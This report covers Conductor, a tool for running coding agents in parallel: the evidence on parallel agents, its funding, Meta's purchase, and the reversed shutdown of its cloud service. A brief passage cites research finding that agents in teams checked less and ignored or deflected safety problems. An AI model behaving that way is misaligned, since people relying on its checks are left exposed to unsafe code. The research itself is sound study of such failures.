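| Who can join | The Mac's user | Members of the organization |

Running agents in the cloud was safer for the developer's own computer. An agent that ran a destructive command in a sandbox could ruin that workspace, but it had no direct access to the developer's documents or to other agents. The separation was incomplete, because file sync wrote the sandbox's contents onto the Mac. In October, Conductor strengthened file sync against repositories with malicious contents. Cloud agents could also run some commands on a user's Mac, and one prompt Conductor suggested in August was "Inspect this file on my Mac."

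The company's code and passwords now sat on other firms' machines, and Conductor stored the chats because the service could not otherwise share or resume them. Some employers did not accept this. Conductor's "enterprise data privacy" setting, for companies with strict rules, blocked new cloud workspaces.

Separate machines also did not help where tasks overlapped. The three copies of the shop would still share one payment account, and the basket fix and the save-for-later feature would still cause a merge conflict.

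### Losing a service and losing an app

Users of an abandoned Mac app keep nearly everything it produced. Conductor's local workspaces were ordinary Git worktrees, which any other tool can open, and the chats were stored on the user's own disk. The installed copy would also keep working for a while, but it might not work forever, because since July the app had required an update to run once Conductor stopped supporting the installed version.

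Because Conductor Cloud was a hosted service, its owner could shut it down for everyone at once. Under the plan of 4 November, cloud users had nine days before their agents stopped accepting messages. Branches they had pushed to GitHub were safe, and Conductor provided a command that moved a workspace and its chats to the Mac. But the moved workspace ran locally, so its agents stopped when the laptop did, and colleagues could no longer open it.

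The environment was harder to move than the code. An install script written for Linux will often fail on a Mac. The settings page hid saved passwords, so a team without its own copies had to recover them from a running workspace or request new ones. Programs built on the API were in the worst position, because the API controlled cloud workspaces, which would no longer exist. A Slack bot that started an agent for every bug report, for example, would need a new service behind it. GitKraken's *Conductor is joining Meta. What that means if you run parallel agents* (2026), a post by a company that sells rival tools, called two weeks "pretty tight", especially for people who had built scripts around the cloud service.

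## How well does running coding agents in parallel work?

A developer can run many agents at once but has to review their work one diff at a time, which limits how many agents are useful. As a simple illustration, suppose an agent works on a task for 40 minutes and the developer spends 10 minutes writing the prompt and reviewing the result. While the agent works, the developer has time to brief and review four other tasks, so one person can keep at most (40 + 10) / 10 = 5 agents busy.

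| Developer's time per task | Agents one person can keep busy | Tasks finished per hour at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 9 | 12 |
| 10 minutes | 5 | 6 |
| 20 minutes | 3 | 3 |
| 40 minutes | 2 | 1.5 |

If review takes longer and the developer needs 20 minutes per task instead of 10, they can keep three agents busy instead of five, and their output halves. Once the developer is fully occupied, the agents' speed doesn't affect output. If agents took 90 minutes per task, the developer could keep ten of them busy but would still finish six tasks an hour, because each task would still need ten minutes of attention. The number of agents someone runs is therefore a poor measure of how much they get done.

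The possible gain is still large. With a single agent, the same developer would finish 1.2 tasks an hour and spend most of the day waiting. But the model overstates output because it assumes that agents never stop to ask a question, that switching between tasks takes no time or effort, and that every result is good enough to merge. If the developer rejects one result in three, six reviews an hour yield four finished tasks.

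### How many agents people run

For *ParallelPilot* (2026), Long, Shi and colleagues interviewed 14 people at their own research organization who regularly ran several coding agents. Eight of them usually had three sessions open, and most worked with two to four. They mainly started a second agent because they were waiting for the first.

All 14 participants described drawbacks. One said that after a while of switching between features, "it'd be over your brain, fried quickly". Another had forgotten what they told the agent in the first window by the time they returned to it. Participants often didn't notice when an agent stopped with a question or an error, so it sat idle until somebody looked. One had let sessions overlap in the same repository, and reconciling the differences took longer than doing the tasks one after another would have.

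The researchers then built ParallelPilot, a tool that plans which tasks can run side by side, keeps a log of each session and shows on one screen which agents need attention. They tested it with 16 developers, most of them fairly new to running agents in parallel. Each developer worked on two small projects, one with the tool and one without, and had 20 minutes to complete six tasks on each.

With ParallelPilot, the developers completed 5.69 of the six tasks on average, compared with 4.19 without it, and finished 63% more tasks per minute. The average peak number of agents rose from 2.31 to 3.25. The developers also found it much easier to notice when an agent had finished or needed help. They did not feel significantly more in control of the agents or more successful at correcting them.

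This trial is the closest thing to a test of an orchestrator like Conductor, and it supports the idea that one good window is better than several terminals. However, the developers did not have to review code, manage pull requests or merge, so the trial left out much of the work that sets the limit in the model. People without the tool could also open as many sessions as they liked, so the trial compared two ways of running several agents and cannot show whether several agents are better than one.

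### Why time savings are hard to measure

METR, a research group that studies what AI systems can do, has run two trials of how AI affects experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. In the first trial, from February to June 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%.

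The second trial began in August 2025 and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that the ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and that the 47 new developers took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no change.

METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, mainly because the trial left out many of the developers and tasks that AI helps most. Some developers refused to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who joined said they held back some tasks for the same reason.

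Running agents in parallel causes a separate problem, which METR judged less severe. Developers found it hard to say how long a task took when they worked on something else while the agent ran. For example, a developer briefs one agent on the shop's basket bug at 9:00 and another on the gift-card page at 9:05. Each briefing takes five minutes, each agent works for 40, and each review takes another five. The developer finishes at 9:55, and each task has taken 50 minutes from start to finish but only ten minutes of the developer's time.

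| What someone might count | Total for both tasks |
|---|---|
| Time from start to finish of each task, added together | 100 minutes |
| Time on the clock from 9:00 to the end | 55 minutes |
| Time the developer spent briefing and reviewing | 20 minutes |

If each task would take 45 minutes by hand, the first method makes AI look slightly slower, while the last makes it look more than four times as fast. METR (2026) has also tried estimating time from transcripts of its own staff's sessions, by counting the ten-minute windows in which a person typed at least one message. Each window counts only once, even if the person was active in several sessions, but this method misses time spent reading a diff without typing.

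Neither METR trial assigned people to use one agent or several, so neither directly tested Conductor's premise. The trials do show that developers' own reports of time saved are weak evidence, particularly when the tasks overlapped.

### When agents share a task

Researchers have studied agents that cooperate on one piece of work more than they have studied agents with separate jobs. In Conductor, each agent usually had its own task and a person merged the results. Studies of cooperation are still relevant because separate tasks can overlap by accident, as the basket fix and the save-for-later feature did.

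*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests pairs of coding agents on 652 tasks built from 12 open-source software libraries. Each task consists of two compatible features that involve overlapping code. Each agent works on one feature in its own copy of the project, and the two can send each other messages. The researchers then merge the results and run the tests for both features. With GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, pairs succeeded 25% of the time, about half the rate of a single agent that did both features. In a smaller experiment on 46 tasks, success fell from 69% with two agents to 47% with three and 30% with four.

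Messages between agents reduced merge conflicts but did not significantly improve success. Agents could agree on who would edit which lines and still write incompatible code. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reproduces an exchange in which one agent warns another that adding a certain section will cause a merge conflict. The second agent replies that it will add the complete section, including the first agent's part, and does so.

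These were 2025 models, and newer ones do better. In May the benchmark's team, CooperBench (2026), published results for GPT-5.5:

| Arrangement | Both features passed | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| One agent does both | 56% | 3 min 50 s |
| Two agents, one feature each | 51% | 3 min 26 s |
| Two agents, one of which leads and combines the work | 61% | 4 min 23 s |

The gap between one agent and two had shrunk to five percentage points, but working in parallel saved only 24 seconds. The true saving was probably smaller, because the single agent ran on busier computers. The team with a leader was the most successful but also the slowest. Its leader typically spent more than two minutes, about half the total time, combining and testing the work after the other agent had finished.

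The scores for two equal agents also depend on how the test handled conflicting changes. It kept only the first agent's version, which lacked the second feature, whereas a Conductor user would have resolved the conflict or asked an agent to do it. The scores therefore show what happens when nobody is responsible for the merge. The leader's extra two minutes give a rough idea of the work that Conductor left to its users.

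*Relic* (2026) reports a further test of Claude Opus 4.6 on 47 of the task pairs. One agent passed 26, two equal agents passed 13, and two agents following a set of rules for dividing and checking work passed 28. The sample is small, but it suggests that newer models still do worse when they coordinate poorly. *Relic* also found that 183 of the benchmark's 652 pairs were broken, so the absolute scores are less reliable than the comparisons.

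*When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (Li, Li et al., 2026) tested Codex, Claude Code and Moonshot's Kimi Code on 354 tasks, with and without subagents. With subagents, all three used more tokens (the units of text that model providers bill for), between 1.41 and 3.31 times as many, and took longer on average. Claude Code's success rate rose from 7% to 21% on the benchmark with the longest tasks, but fell from 83% to 59% on short bug fixes.

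Extra agents can waste time. In one failed run, the main agent had 40 minutes to rebuild a program for processing biological data. After 17 minutes it gave parts of the job to 20 helpers, then waited for all of them to finish. Time ran out with 18 still working, and the main agent never assembled or tested the whole program. The result passed 92 of 440 tests. About a quarter of all the coordination failures that Li and colleagues identified involved agents writing to the same files or overwriting each other's work. Separate worktrees prevent many such accidents, so this part of the evidence favours Conductor's design.

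Sharing a task can also make agents less careful. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan et al., 2026) studied diffusion of responsibility, group members' tendency to leave a problem for someone else. On software and consulting tasks, agents in teams checked less than single agents and more often ignored or deflected safety problems. Letting them criticize each other's work did not reliably help, but naming one agent as responsible for safety did. With Conductor, the developer who reviewed and merged the work was the natural person to hold that responsibility, provided they read the diffs.

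### When the tasks are separate

Merge conflicts are the most direct measure of whether supposedly separate tasks are separate. Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026), in *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, examined 33,596 pull requests by coding agents in 2,807 repositories. About 79% were open at the same time as another agent's pull request in the same repository. The researchers picked one pair of these simultaneously open pull requests from each of 747 repositories and tried to merge the two branches, which was possible for 716 pairs.

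Pairs of pull requests conflicted 19.8% of the time when the same kind of agent had written both, and 41.7% of the time when different agents had. The higher rate is relevant to Conductor, whose users could mix agents, but it comes from only 115 pairs. It also does not prove that mixing agents causes conflicts, because repositories that use several agents may differ in other ways, such as having more people working on the same code.

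Even the lower rate matters as the number of branches grows. Going from three open branches to five raises the number of pairs from three to ten. If a fifth of pairs conflicted in one developer's project, five branches would contain about two conflicting pairs on average. This is only an illustration, since a developer who chooses tasks carefully should see fewer conflicts than random pairs of pull requests would produce. Some conflicts also take only seconds to fix.

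It is also unclear whether agents cause conflicts more often than people do. *AgenticFlict* (2026) found that 27.67% of more than 107,000 agent pull requests conflicted with the branch they were meant to join, but it does not yet include the same measurement for pull requests written by humans. Both studies count only conflicts that Git can detect, so they miss failures like the one caused by the renamed basket code.

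### Review as the limiting step

The best evidence on review comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers at a software company and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief asked engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year by using AI. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21 to 44 a month. After allowing for changes that affected the whole company, the researchers attribute a 1.46-fold increase to the use of AI.

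The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed automatically rose from 19% to 84%.

In the capacity model, the company moved up the table by spending less human time on each change. This caused no obvious damage. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature after merging AI-written code. But these coarse measures can miss hidden faults and hard-to-maintain code. The study also did not record how many agents each developer ran at once, so it shows the effect of more AI-written code in general.

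*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) found a similar strain at a large multinational software company, based on 24 interviews and a survey with 2,590 respondents. Among those who could compare with the time before AI-written code, 56% said keeping up with reviews had become harder and 22% said it had become easier. More reviewers also reported changes that were too large and authors who could not explain their own code.

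That last problem is another drawback of running many agents. A developer who skims five diffs and opens five pull requests may save time, but colleagues then have to work out what the code is for. The capacity model includes only the developer's own time. In a team, the limit also depends on reviewers, who may be receiving pull requests from several developers with five agents each.

AI can do some of the reviewing, and 78% of respondents in the survey said it had improved the quality of their reviews. But those who used it reported slightly more difficulty keeping up, perhaps because overloaded reviewers are more likely to turn to AI. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) similarly found that after open-source projects adopted GitHub's AI reviewer, their maintainers reviewed about 10% more pull requests and 14% more comments on each.

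Newman and colleagues recommend that developers get an AI review before they submit a pull request, so that their teammates see fewer avoidable mistakes. Conductor's Review button let developers do this, but they still had to judge the comments and understand the result.

### Users' accounts and the missing study

People who run agents in parallel often like it. Sverre, for example, liked Conductor. One developer told Long and colleagues in an interview that answering and redirecting five or six agents felt like "doing full-time coding again", after years of waiting for computers to finish. Long and colleagues also cite a report by Cursor, which sells coding agents, that parallel agents can double a developer's weekly pull requests.

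These accounts fit the studies better than they may seem to. A second or third agent can do useful work while a developer waits for the first. The doubling is also plausible, since He and colleagues measured about the same increase across a whole company, although they did not trace it to parallel agents. But a count of pull requests doesn't include the work of reviewing them, much of which falls on other people. Someone who feels busy all day may be getting more done, or may be spending the day switching between windows.

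No published study appears to have measured Conductor itself. There are no independent figures for how many workspaces its users ran at once, how many branches they merged or discarded, or how often those branches conflicted. Nobody has compared developers using Conductor with developers using the same agents in ordinary terminal windows, or with developers using one agent at a time. Conductor's claims about its growth would not show whether it saves time, because people can adopt a tool quickly even if it doesn't.

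A useful trial would randomly assign developers to work with one agent or several, and count only changes still in the project some weeks later. It would also include the time colleagues spent on review, which the ParallelPilot trial left out.

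## Who founded and funded Conductor, and how was it sold?

Charlie Holtz and Jackson de Campos founded the company in the summer of 2024, and it spent its first year on other products before releasing Conductor in July 2025. Investors put $22 million into the company eight months later, and Meta bought it seven months after that.

### The founders

Holtz and de Campos met playing ultimate frisbee at Brown University. Y Combinator, one of their investors, says in its profile *Conductor* that Holtz studied cognitive neuroscience at Brown, worked as a quantitative developer at the hedge fund Point72, and then led growth at Replicate, which runs AI models for other programmers to build on. At Replicate he made a demonstration that went viral, in which an AI model narrated his webcam feed in an imitation of David Attenborough's voice.

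De Campos researched automated negotiating agents at Brown. He then joined Netflix and built the machine-learning infrastructure that picks the artwork viewers see for each show, according to Y Combinator's *Melty*. He and Holtz had written Shindig, a program for hosting a party from the command line.

They joined the summer 2024 batch of Y Combinator, which gives groups of startups money and a few months of advice in return for a share of each company. Their company's legal name is Melty, Inc., after the first product it launched. Conductor's June 2026 privacy notice still used that name.

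### Melty and Chorus

The founders tried twelve ideas during the Y Combinator programme, according to *Solving Real Friction*, a summary of an interview with both of them. The first was an agent that controlled a web browser to book things such as tennis courts. Their friends hated the prototypes. Aaron Epstein, their adviser at Y Combinator, suggested a poster with their own faces and the words "Make something these guys want", and they turned to tools for programmers. The summary is second-hand, but the dates fit. Holtz and de Campos had been working on Melty for 28 days when they launched it on 2 September 2024, which leaves the first part of the summer for the other ideas.

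Melty was a code editor based on Microsoft's VS Code. It could change code across several files and write its own commits, and the founders said it already wrote about half of its own code. Holtz explained why they built it in a post quoted in The Decoder's *AI editor Melty aims to support developers*. With existing tools, he and de Campos kept copying code out of Claude, "juggling ten chats for the same task" and committing bugs that caused trouble later. A later version made every chat message a Git commit, so a developer could undo a step in the conversation and the matching code change together.

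*Solving Real Friction* reports that the founders also made early attempts at something like Conductor, but that the models of the time needed too much supervision and were not yet good at using tools. These limits plausibly explain why the founders could not build it until later.

Their next product was Chorus, a Mac app that sent a question to several AI models and showed the answers side by side. On the programmers' forum Hacker News, Holtz described it as "an experimental winter break project". He and de Campos were tired of switching between separate apps for ChatGPT, Claude and models running on their own computers. Chorus was free at first because the company passed users' questions through its own server and paid for the answers. Holtz recognized that the company could not keep doing this if many people used Chorus, and during the discussion he added an option for users to supply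 their own API keys.

Chorus found some devoted users. Congdon (2025), in *Chorus is Good Software*, wrote that within days of trying it he was recommending it to everyone he talked to about AI. But it had competition from the start. Commenters on Hacker News named several apps that already did much the same thing, and Congdon thought that by the end of 2025 the official ChatGPT and Claude apps had largely caught up with Chorus on features such as editing earlier messages. Competition may have made it easier for the founders to move on, though they have not given it as a reason. In December 2025, with Conductor now their main product, they released Chorus's code for anyone to use and modify.

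### How an internal tool became the product

Conductor came out of the work on Chorus. In his conference talk *Orchestras, not Factories*, Holtz (2026) said that he and de Campos began using Claude Code heavily in February 2025 and started to organize all their work around it. They cloned their repository five times so that several agents could work at once, then discovered worktrees, and gradually built an internal tool to manage the copies.

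The founders' 2025 launch post, in Y Combinator's *Conductor*, gives different details. They wrote that they began doing most of their development through Claude Code in June, and they mentioned three copies of the repository. The two accounts are compatible if the founders adopted Claude Code gradually and made more copies later. Where the accounts differ, the launch post is probably more reliable, since the founders wrote it within weeks of the events.

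Holtz built the first prototype in a few days. According to *Solving Real Friction*, De Campos told him that it was not at all what he had wanted but was "really impressive", and going from first code to release took three weeks. The founders used each version to build the next. Holtz was convinced when he gave one agent a task, opened a second workspace for another, and saw an unread dot appear beside the first because its agent had finished.

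Conductor was free at launch. It avoided the problem with Chorus because users paid for their own agents. Each new user cost the company very little, so it could keep the app free while it looked for something to charge for.

Holtz said in his talk that the team had to rewrite the whole app "a couple of times" because it had let AI-written code into places that needed more care. The team then marked out "slop-free zones", parts of the project where a person must review every change. One was the file that controls changes to the structure of the app's database. The team was much less strict about the rest of the code.

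Conductor launched in July 2025, according to the company. Mastra's *How to Orchestrate Coding Agents with Conductor, with Charlie Holtz* (2026) gave the same month in February 2026, so KIberblick's report of the sale is wrong to put the launch in summer 2026. Sunil (2026), in *Meta acquires AI coding startup Conductor*, writes that the core product launched "only last summer", which in November 2026 could mean summer 2025 or summer 2026.

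### The seed round and the Series A

Ilya Sukhar of the investment firm Matrix led Conductor's seed round, the stage at which a startup usually raises its first substantial outside money. The company does not seem to have published the round's date or size. Its hiring page gives a total of $24 million raised. Subtracting the $22 million Series A, the next and normally larger round, leaves about $2 million for everything earlier, which may include Y Combinator's investment as well as the seed round. Both figures are rounded, so this is only an estimate.

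Conductor (2026) announced the Series A on 30 March 2026. The money came from these investors:

| Investor | What Conductor disclosed |
|---|---|
| Matrix | Ilya Sukhar, who had led the seed round, joined the board |
| Spark | Nabeel Hyatt made the investment |
| Y Combinator | Had backed the company since 2024 |
| Founders of Notion and Linear | Invested as individuals, amounts not given |

The announcement did not disclose the company's valuation. Conductor's first version had run small teams of agents on a MacBook. In the announcement, the company described plans to build a platform for "huge AI organizations", available from a phone or inside a customer's own private cloud. That summer's cloud service was the first large step toward this.

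Three days after the Series A, Conductor (2026) announced that cmd was "joining" it. Guillaume Sabran had created cmd to bring AI into Xcode, Apple's program for building iPhone and Mac apps. He had worked at Snap and then spent six years at Airbnb, where he managed the team responsible for the foundations of its iPhone app. Holtz and de Campos knew him as one of their earliest heavy users, who kept reporting bugs through Conductor's feedback page. Conductor gave no price for cmd and did not say whether it had bought a company or only hired its founder. Sabran's experience would have been useful for the iPhone app that Conductor released in October.

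The team stayed small, with seven people listed on the hiring page. Besides the founders and Sabran, they included Sam Lehman, a former investor who ran operations and had also met the founders through frisbee at Brown. The team worked together in San Francisco about five days a week. Conductor's Y Combinator profile listed jobs paying $175,000 to $300,000 a year, some open to new graduates.

### What the growth figures do and do not show

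In the Series A announcement, Conductor claimed "enormous user growth (10x since January)". It did not publish the number of users in January, so its total number of users is unclear from the claim. The same phrase appears on the undated hiring page and in *Solving Real Friction*, which presents Conductor Cloud as that day's news. In those two sources, the period covered is unclear, and so is the rate of growth.

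The only total comes from AI Engineer's *Conductor*, a page by the organizers of the conference where Holtz spoke. It reports that in August 2026 the company "described its reach as more than 100,000 builders". "Reach" might mean people who had downloaded the app, created an account or used it that month. These numbers can differ widely for a free app, because many people try one only once. The app collected data on how and when people used it, according to its privacy notice, so Conductor could probably count its active users, but it has not published the figure.

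Conductor also said in its Series A announcement that Google, Meta, Amazon, Spotify, Datadog and several others "all have dozens of engineers using Conductor". That is a small number for companies as large as Google and Amazon, and because the Mac app was free, engineers could install it without their employer choosing or paying for it. Still, by Conductor's account, some Meta engineers were using the app seven months before the purchase.

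Some of the other companies Conductor named had ties to it. The hiring page lists Linear, Vercel, Ramp, Notion and Stripe. The founders of Linear and Notion had invested in Conductor, and Vercel supplied the machines for its cloud service. Conductor also claimed that Y Combinator startups were writing all their code in the app, but didn't say how many. Y Combinator was also an investor. Engineers at the companies with ties to Conductor may well have liked the app, but they had more reason than most to try it.

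None of the figures covers revenue. Conductor charged for its cloud service and team features, but local workspaces were free, so even 100,000 active users could have brought in very little money. The company has not disclosed how many people paid, how much they paid or whether they remained customers.

### The announcement of 4 November

The news site Axios first reported the purchase on 4 November 2026. Holtz confirmed it the same day on X and on Conductor's website. Dina reports that Meta confirmed it to TechCrunch, another news site, but declined to comment further. Almost everything public about the deal therefore comes from Holtz.

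In his announcement, he said Conductor was "joining Meta", had "big, crazy plans for the next interface", and would have something new for users early in 2027. On the same page, the company said it couldn't share much yet about what the team would build, and gave a timetable for closing the existing products.

Holtz wrote on X that he was eager to work with Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, and Nat Friedman, who runs product at Meta Superintelligence Labs. Sunil reports that Holtz was convinced the division had "the highest talent density of all the labs". Holtz was praising his new employer, and he offered no comparison to support the claim.

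Neither side has explained why the founders sold so soon after raising money. The company was probably not short of cash. Ten employees at the top of the advertised salary range would cost $3 million a year, and the Series A alone would cover that for seven years. The company has not published the costs of its cloud service, but they would have had to be very large to use up $22 million in seven months. It seems more likely that the founders and investors found the offer attractive, but this is a guess.

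### What the companies did not disclose

Neither company has disclosed the price, and no later report appears to have found it. Meta may never have to disclose it, because a listed company generally has to itemize only the purchases that matter to its shareholders. In October, Meta announced plans to raise $97.5 billion by selling shares. Even a price of $1 billion for Conductor, a figure no evidence supports, would be about 1% of that.

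The structure of the deal is also unknown. Meta could have bought the shares of Melty, Inc., which would normally bring the company's contracts and debts, or only selected assets such as the code and the name. It could also have hired the staff and paid the investors separately. Meta did something similar in March 2026 with Dreamer, a startup whose product helped people create AI agents. Bloomberg's *Meta Hires Former Google Execs Behind AI Startup Dreamer* (2026) described that deal as the hiring of the founders and team, and reported that Dreamer's backers would get their money back.

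The evidence suggests that Meta actually bought Conductor. Meta confirmed the purchase, and the announcement page's footer reads "Conductor from Meta" and "© 2026 Meta". The copyright line does not show what Meta bought or whether Melty, Inc. still exists.

What the investors received depends on the price and on terms that Conductor has never published. Investors in startups commonly have the right to take back what they put in before founders and staff receive anything, or to take their percentage of the price if that is worth more. Suppose Conductor's investors had this right on the full $24 million and together owned 20% of the company:

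| Price paid by Meta | Investors receive | Founders and staff receive |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $20 million | Nothing |
| $60 million | $24 million | $36 million |
| $120 million | $24 million | $96 million |
| $240 million | $48 million | $192 million |

The 20% and the prices are invented, but the pattern is common. Between $24 million and $120 million, every extra dollar would go to the founders and staff rather than the investors. A buyer can also put part of its offer into pay for employees who stay, and investors get no share of that. So a leaked price alone would not show whether Matrix and Spark made a good return on their seven-month investment.

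Nobody has published the number of people who moved to Meta either. Holtz said the team would join Meta Superintelligence Labs. Ten people signed the announcement with their first names, seven of which match names on the hiring page. Ten is therefore a reasonable estimate of the team's size at the time of the sale, but some of the signers may not have accepted jobs at Meta.

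## What happened to Conductor's users and their data?

On 4 November 2026, Conductor gave its users a timetable for closing both the cloud service and the Mac app, with the cloud service due to close on 20 November. Conductor dropped the plan some time between 9 and 24 November, and the cloud service probably stayed open past its closing date. But users could not have known this in the first days, when they had to decide whether to move their work.

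### The timetable of 4 November

Conductor published these dates with the announcement that it was joining Meta:

| Date | Planned change | Days after the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Wednesday 4 November | New users can no longer sign up or download the app. Free users cannot upgrade, and paying users keep the paid features at no charge | 0 |
| Friday 13 November | The cloud service becomes read-only. Users can read old chats and export data but cannot send messages. Subscribers get a refund | 9 |
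| Friday 20 November | The cloud service closes, and Conductor begins deleting its users' data | 16 |
| Early 2027 | The Mac app stops receiving new models and critical bug fixes | About two months or more |

Cloud users had sixteen days to get their data out, but their agents would take instructions for only the first nine. Those nine days included a weekend, leaving six full working days between the announcement and the read-only date. The service would have lasted 113 days from the full launch that Conductor announced on 30 July to the planned closure.

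Sign-ups stopped immediately. A team that hired a developer on 5 November presumably could not get them an account, so the new developer could not join the team's cloud workspaces even though the service was still running. Free users could not try the cloud service in its last days either, because it required the paid plan.

Conductor did not explain what would happen to an agent that was still working on a task on 13 November. The agent could not have continued for long, because every cloud sandbox stopped within a day. Once the service refused new messages, nobody could have restarted the agent.

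Attributable reactions from Conductor's users are hard to find. The clearest published response came from a competitor, GitKraken, which wrote on 9 November that for anyone who relied on Conductor as their main tool, "this kind of sucks". GitKraken hoped to win these users as customers, so its post is poor evidence of how they felt. It complained that they had two weeks to leave. This was fair and even understated the problem, since only four days remained when GitKraken published the post before the agents were due to stop responding.

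### Two ways to get work out

Version 0.93.0 of the app, also released on 4 November, gave users two ways to save their cloud work (Conductor, 2026). "Transfer to local" moved one workspace and its chats to the user's Mac, and "Export data" produced an archive of all the user's Conductor data.

Transferring a workspace was useful for unfinished work. If the shop's developer had a half-written gift-card page in the cloud on 10 November, they could right-click the workspace and transfer it to their Mac, along with the branch and the conversation with Codex. They could then ask Codex to continue, but it would now run on the Mac and need a login there. Conductor's instructions covered one workspace at a time, so a team with forty open tasks would have to transfer each one separately.

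The export was better for finished work. A team might want to keep an old chat that explains why an agent built the payment page a certain way, without needing to reopen the task. Conductor did not list the archive's contents or file formats, or describe any way to load it into another program.

It is also unclear how much of a team's work one person could export. The export button was in the account settings, and Conductor described the result as "all your data". In a shared workspace, several colleagues may have written to the same agent, and one of them may since have left the company. Conductor did not explain whose archive would include that conversation, so a cautious team would have asked every member to export their data.

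Users could also save part of their work with tools that they already had:

| Method | What it carried over | What it left behind or left unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer to local | One workspace and its chats | Colleagues' access and the team's cloud setup |
| Export data | An archive of the user's data | The exact contents, and whether they included colleagues' chats |
| File sync | A copy of the workspace's files on the Mac | The chats |
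| Pushing the branch to GitHub | The committed changes and their history | The chats, uncommitted changes and files that Git ignores |

A user preparing for a shutdown could mistake the synced folder on their Mac for a complete copy of the project, but it did not include any conversations with the agent. According to Conductor, each member also had to turn on file sync separately, so one developer's synced folder did not mean that a colleague had one.

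Another change in version 0.93.0 let users see an archived cloud workspace's pull requests, last known changes and list of files, so they could check whether an old task contained anything worth keeping. Conductor listed this as an ordinary improvement and did not connect it with the closure.

Both methods probably remained available during the read-only week. Conductor's notice promised only that people could "export data" in that period, but its answer to a question about exporting described the transfer first. The safe deadline was 20 November, when Conductor said it would "begin" deleting data. It did not say how long deletion would take, so some data might have survived for a while, but users could not count on getting it back.

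The notice did not cover routines, which cloud users could set up to create workspaces and run agents in them automatically. Conductor was still improving this feature two weeks before the announcement, according to its notes for October. Neither the transfer nor the export came with a promise that routines would keep running on a Mac.

### Refunds

Conductor promised a refund to "active subscribers" and listed it under 13 November, the day the cloud service was due to become read-only. It repeated the promise in answer to a hypothetical question from a new subscriber. It did not mention needing to apply, which suggests the refund would be automatic.

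Conductor did not state how much it would refund. Suppose a subscriber had paid a hypothetical $30 on 1 November for the month. A full refund would be $30. A refund for the days from 4 November, when the paid features became free, would be $27, and one for the days from 13 November would be $18. The difference is small for one subscriber, but for a company that paid for a hundred people it could reach $1,200.

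The refund could cover only what people had paid Conductor. Their separate subscriptions with Anthropic, OpenAI and other providers continued and were still useful, because the same agents run in other tools.

Conductor later reversed course and said it would stay open, but its short update included nothing about money. That leaves unclear whether subscribers who were due a refund still received it, or when Conductor would start charging again for features it had made free.

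### Was the Mac app going to stop working?

In the questions and answers under the announcement, Conductor wrote that the Mac app would "start winding down in early 2027" and that the company would delete all user data "when the app shuts down". In the release notes, Conductor promised new models and critical bug fixes until early 2027, which could be read to mean that the app would keep working after that without updates.

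The second description is more specific, and it fits Holtz's letter on the same page, where he wrote that Conductor would keep working as normal until early the next year. The plan on 4 November was therefore to close the app itself. Ending updates would have been part of that, and the release notes covered only that part.

Conductor did not say whether installed copies of the app would stop opening. It could have blocked them, because the app could require an update before running. A copy that still opened would soon have been out of date, because it would have kept the last version of Claude Code it received. Conductor had updated the version inside the app from 2.1.308 to 2.1.321 between 23 October and 9 November.

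The promised deletion would have affected less than the phrase "all Conductor user data" suggests. People who worked only on their Macs had their code and chats on their own disks, and nothing in the notice suggests that Conductor meant to erase them there. The company could delete the data it held itself, such as account details and usage records. Cloud users had more to lose, and deletion of their data was due to begin on 20 November.

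### How the plan changed

The closure was still going ahead on 9 November, when Conductor released version 0.94.0. That version fixed a link in cloud users' shutdown banner, which had been opening the company's homepage instead of the announcement. A later patch, 0.94.2, removed the banner from cloud workspaces. By 24 November, Conductor had also updated its 4 November notes to say that it "is back".

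Neither the patch nor the added line has a date of its own, and both deadlines for the cloud service fall within the possible period. The consequences for users depend on when Conductor changed its mind:

| When Conductor dropped the plan | What cloud users would have experienced |
|---|---|
| Before 13 November | Uncertainty and perhaps an unnecessary move, but no interruption |
| From 13 to 19 November | Possibly several days in which they could not send messages to agents |
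| On or after 20 November | Possibly a closed service and the first deletions |

The patch makes the last of these less likely. Conductor removed the banner from cloud workspaces, so it evidently expected people to be using them when the patch came out. If it had already closed the service and deleted the contents, it would have had more to announce than the removal of a banner. But "is back" could mean that something had stopped for a time, or it could just be a cheerful way to announce a change of plan. Conductor does not appear to have said whether the service ever became read-only or whether it deleted any data.

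Conductor still appears to be in development. By 3 December, Conductor (2026) had changed its website's banner from "Conductor is joining Meta" to "Building Conductor at Meta". By then, the November releases had also moved to the second page of the release notes, which suggests that several newer ones had come out. Conductor has added new agents since the sale, although it had promised only new models and critical fixes for the app's last months.

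The new banner and the patch make it unlikely that the cloud service closed on 20 November, though they don't directly confirm that it was running after that date, since the banner is about Conductor as a whole. The early 2027 date for the Mac app has presumably lapsed too, because Conductor added its correction directly below a list that included both products. Conductor did not give a new end date for either product or explain the reversal.

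The change came too late for some teams, which had already moved their work. A team that had transferred its workspaces to the Mac could push the branches to GitHub and open new cloud workspaces from them. This would bring back the code but might not bring back the chats, because Conductor described a transfer only from the cloud to the Mac. Teams that had moved to another tool would have to decide whether to return to Conductor, which had given them nine days' notice.

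### What Conductor could see before the sale

How much the change of owner affects a user's privacy depends mainly on where their agents ran. Code and chats in local workspaces stayed on the Mac, except for the first messages, which the app used for chat titles. For the cloud service, Conductor said in its privacy notice of 12 June 2026 that it had "additional technical access" to code, logs, chat history and some exchanges between customers and AI providers.

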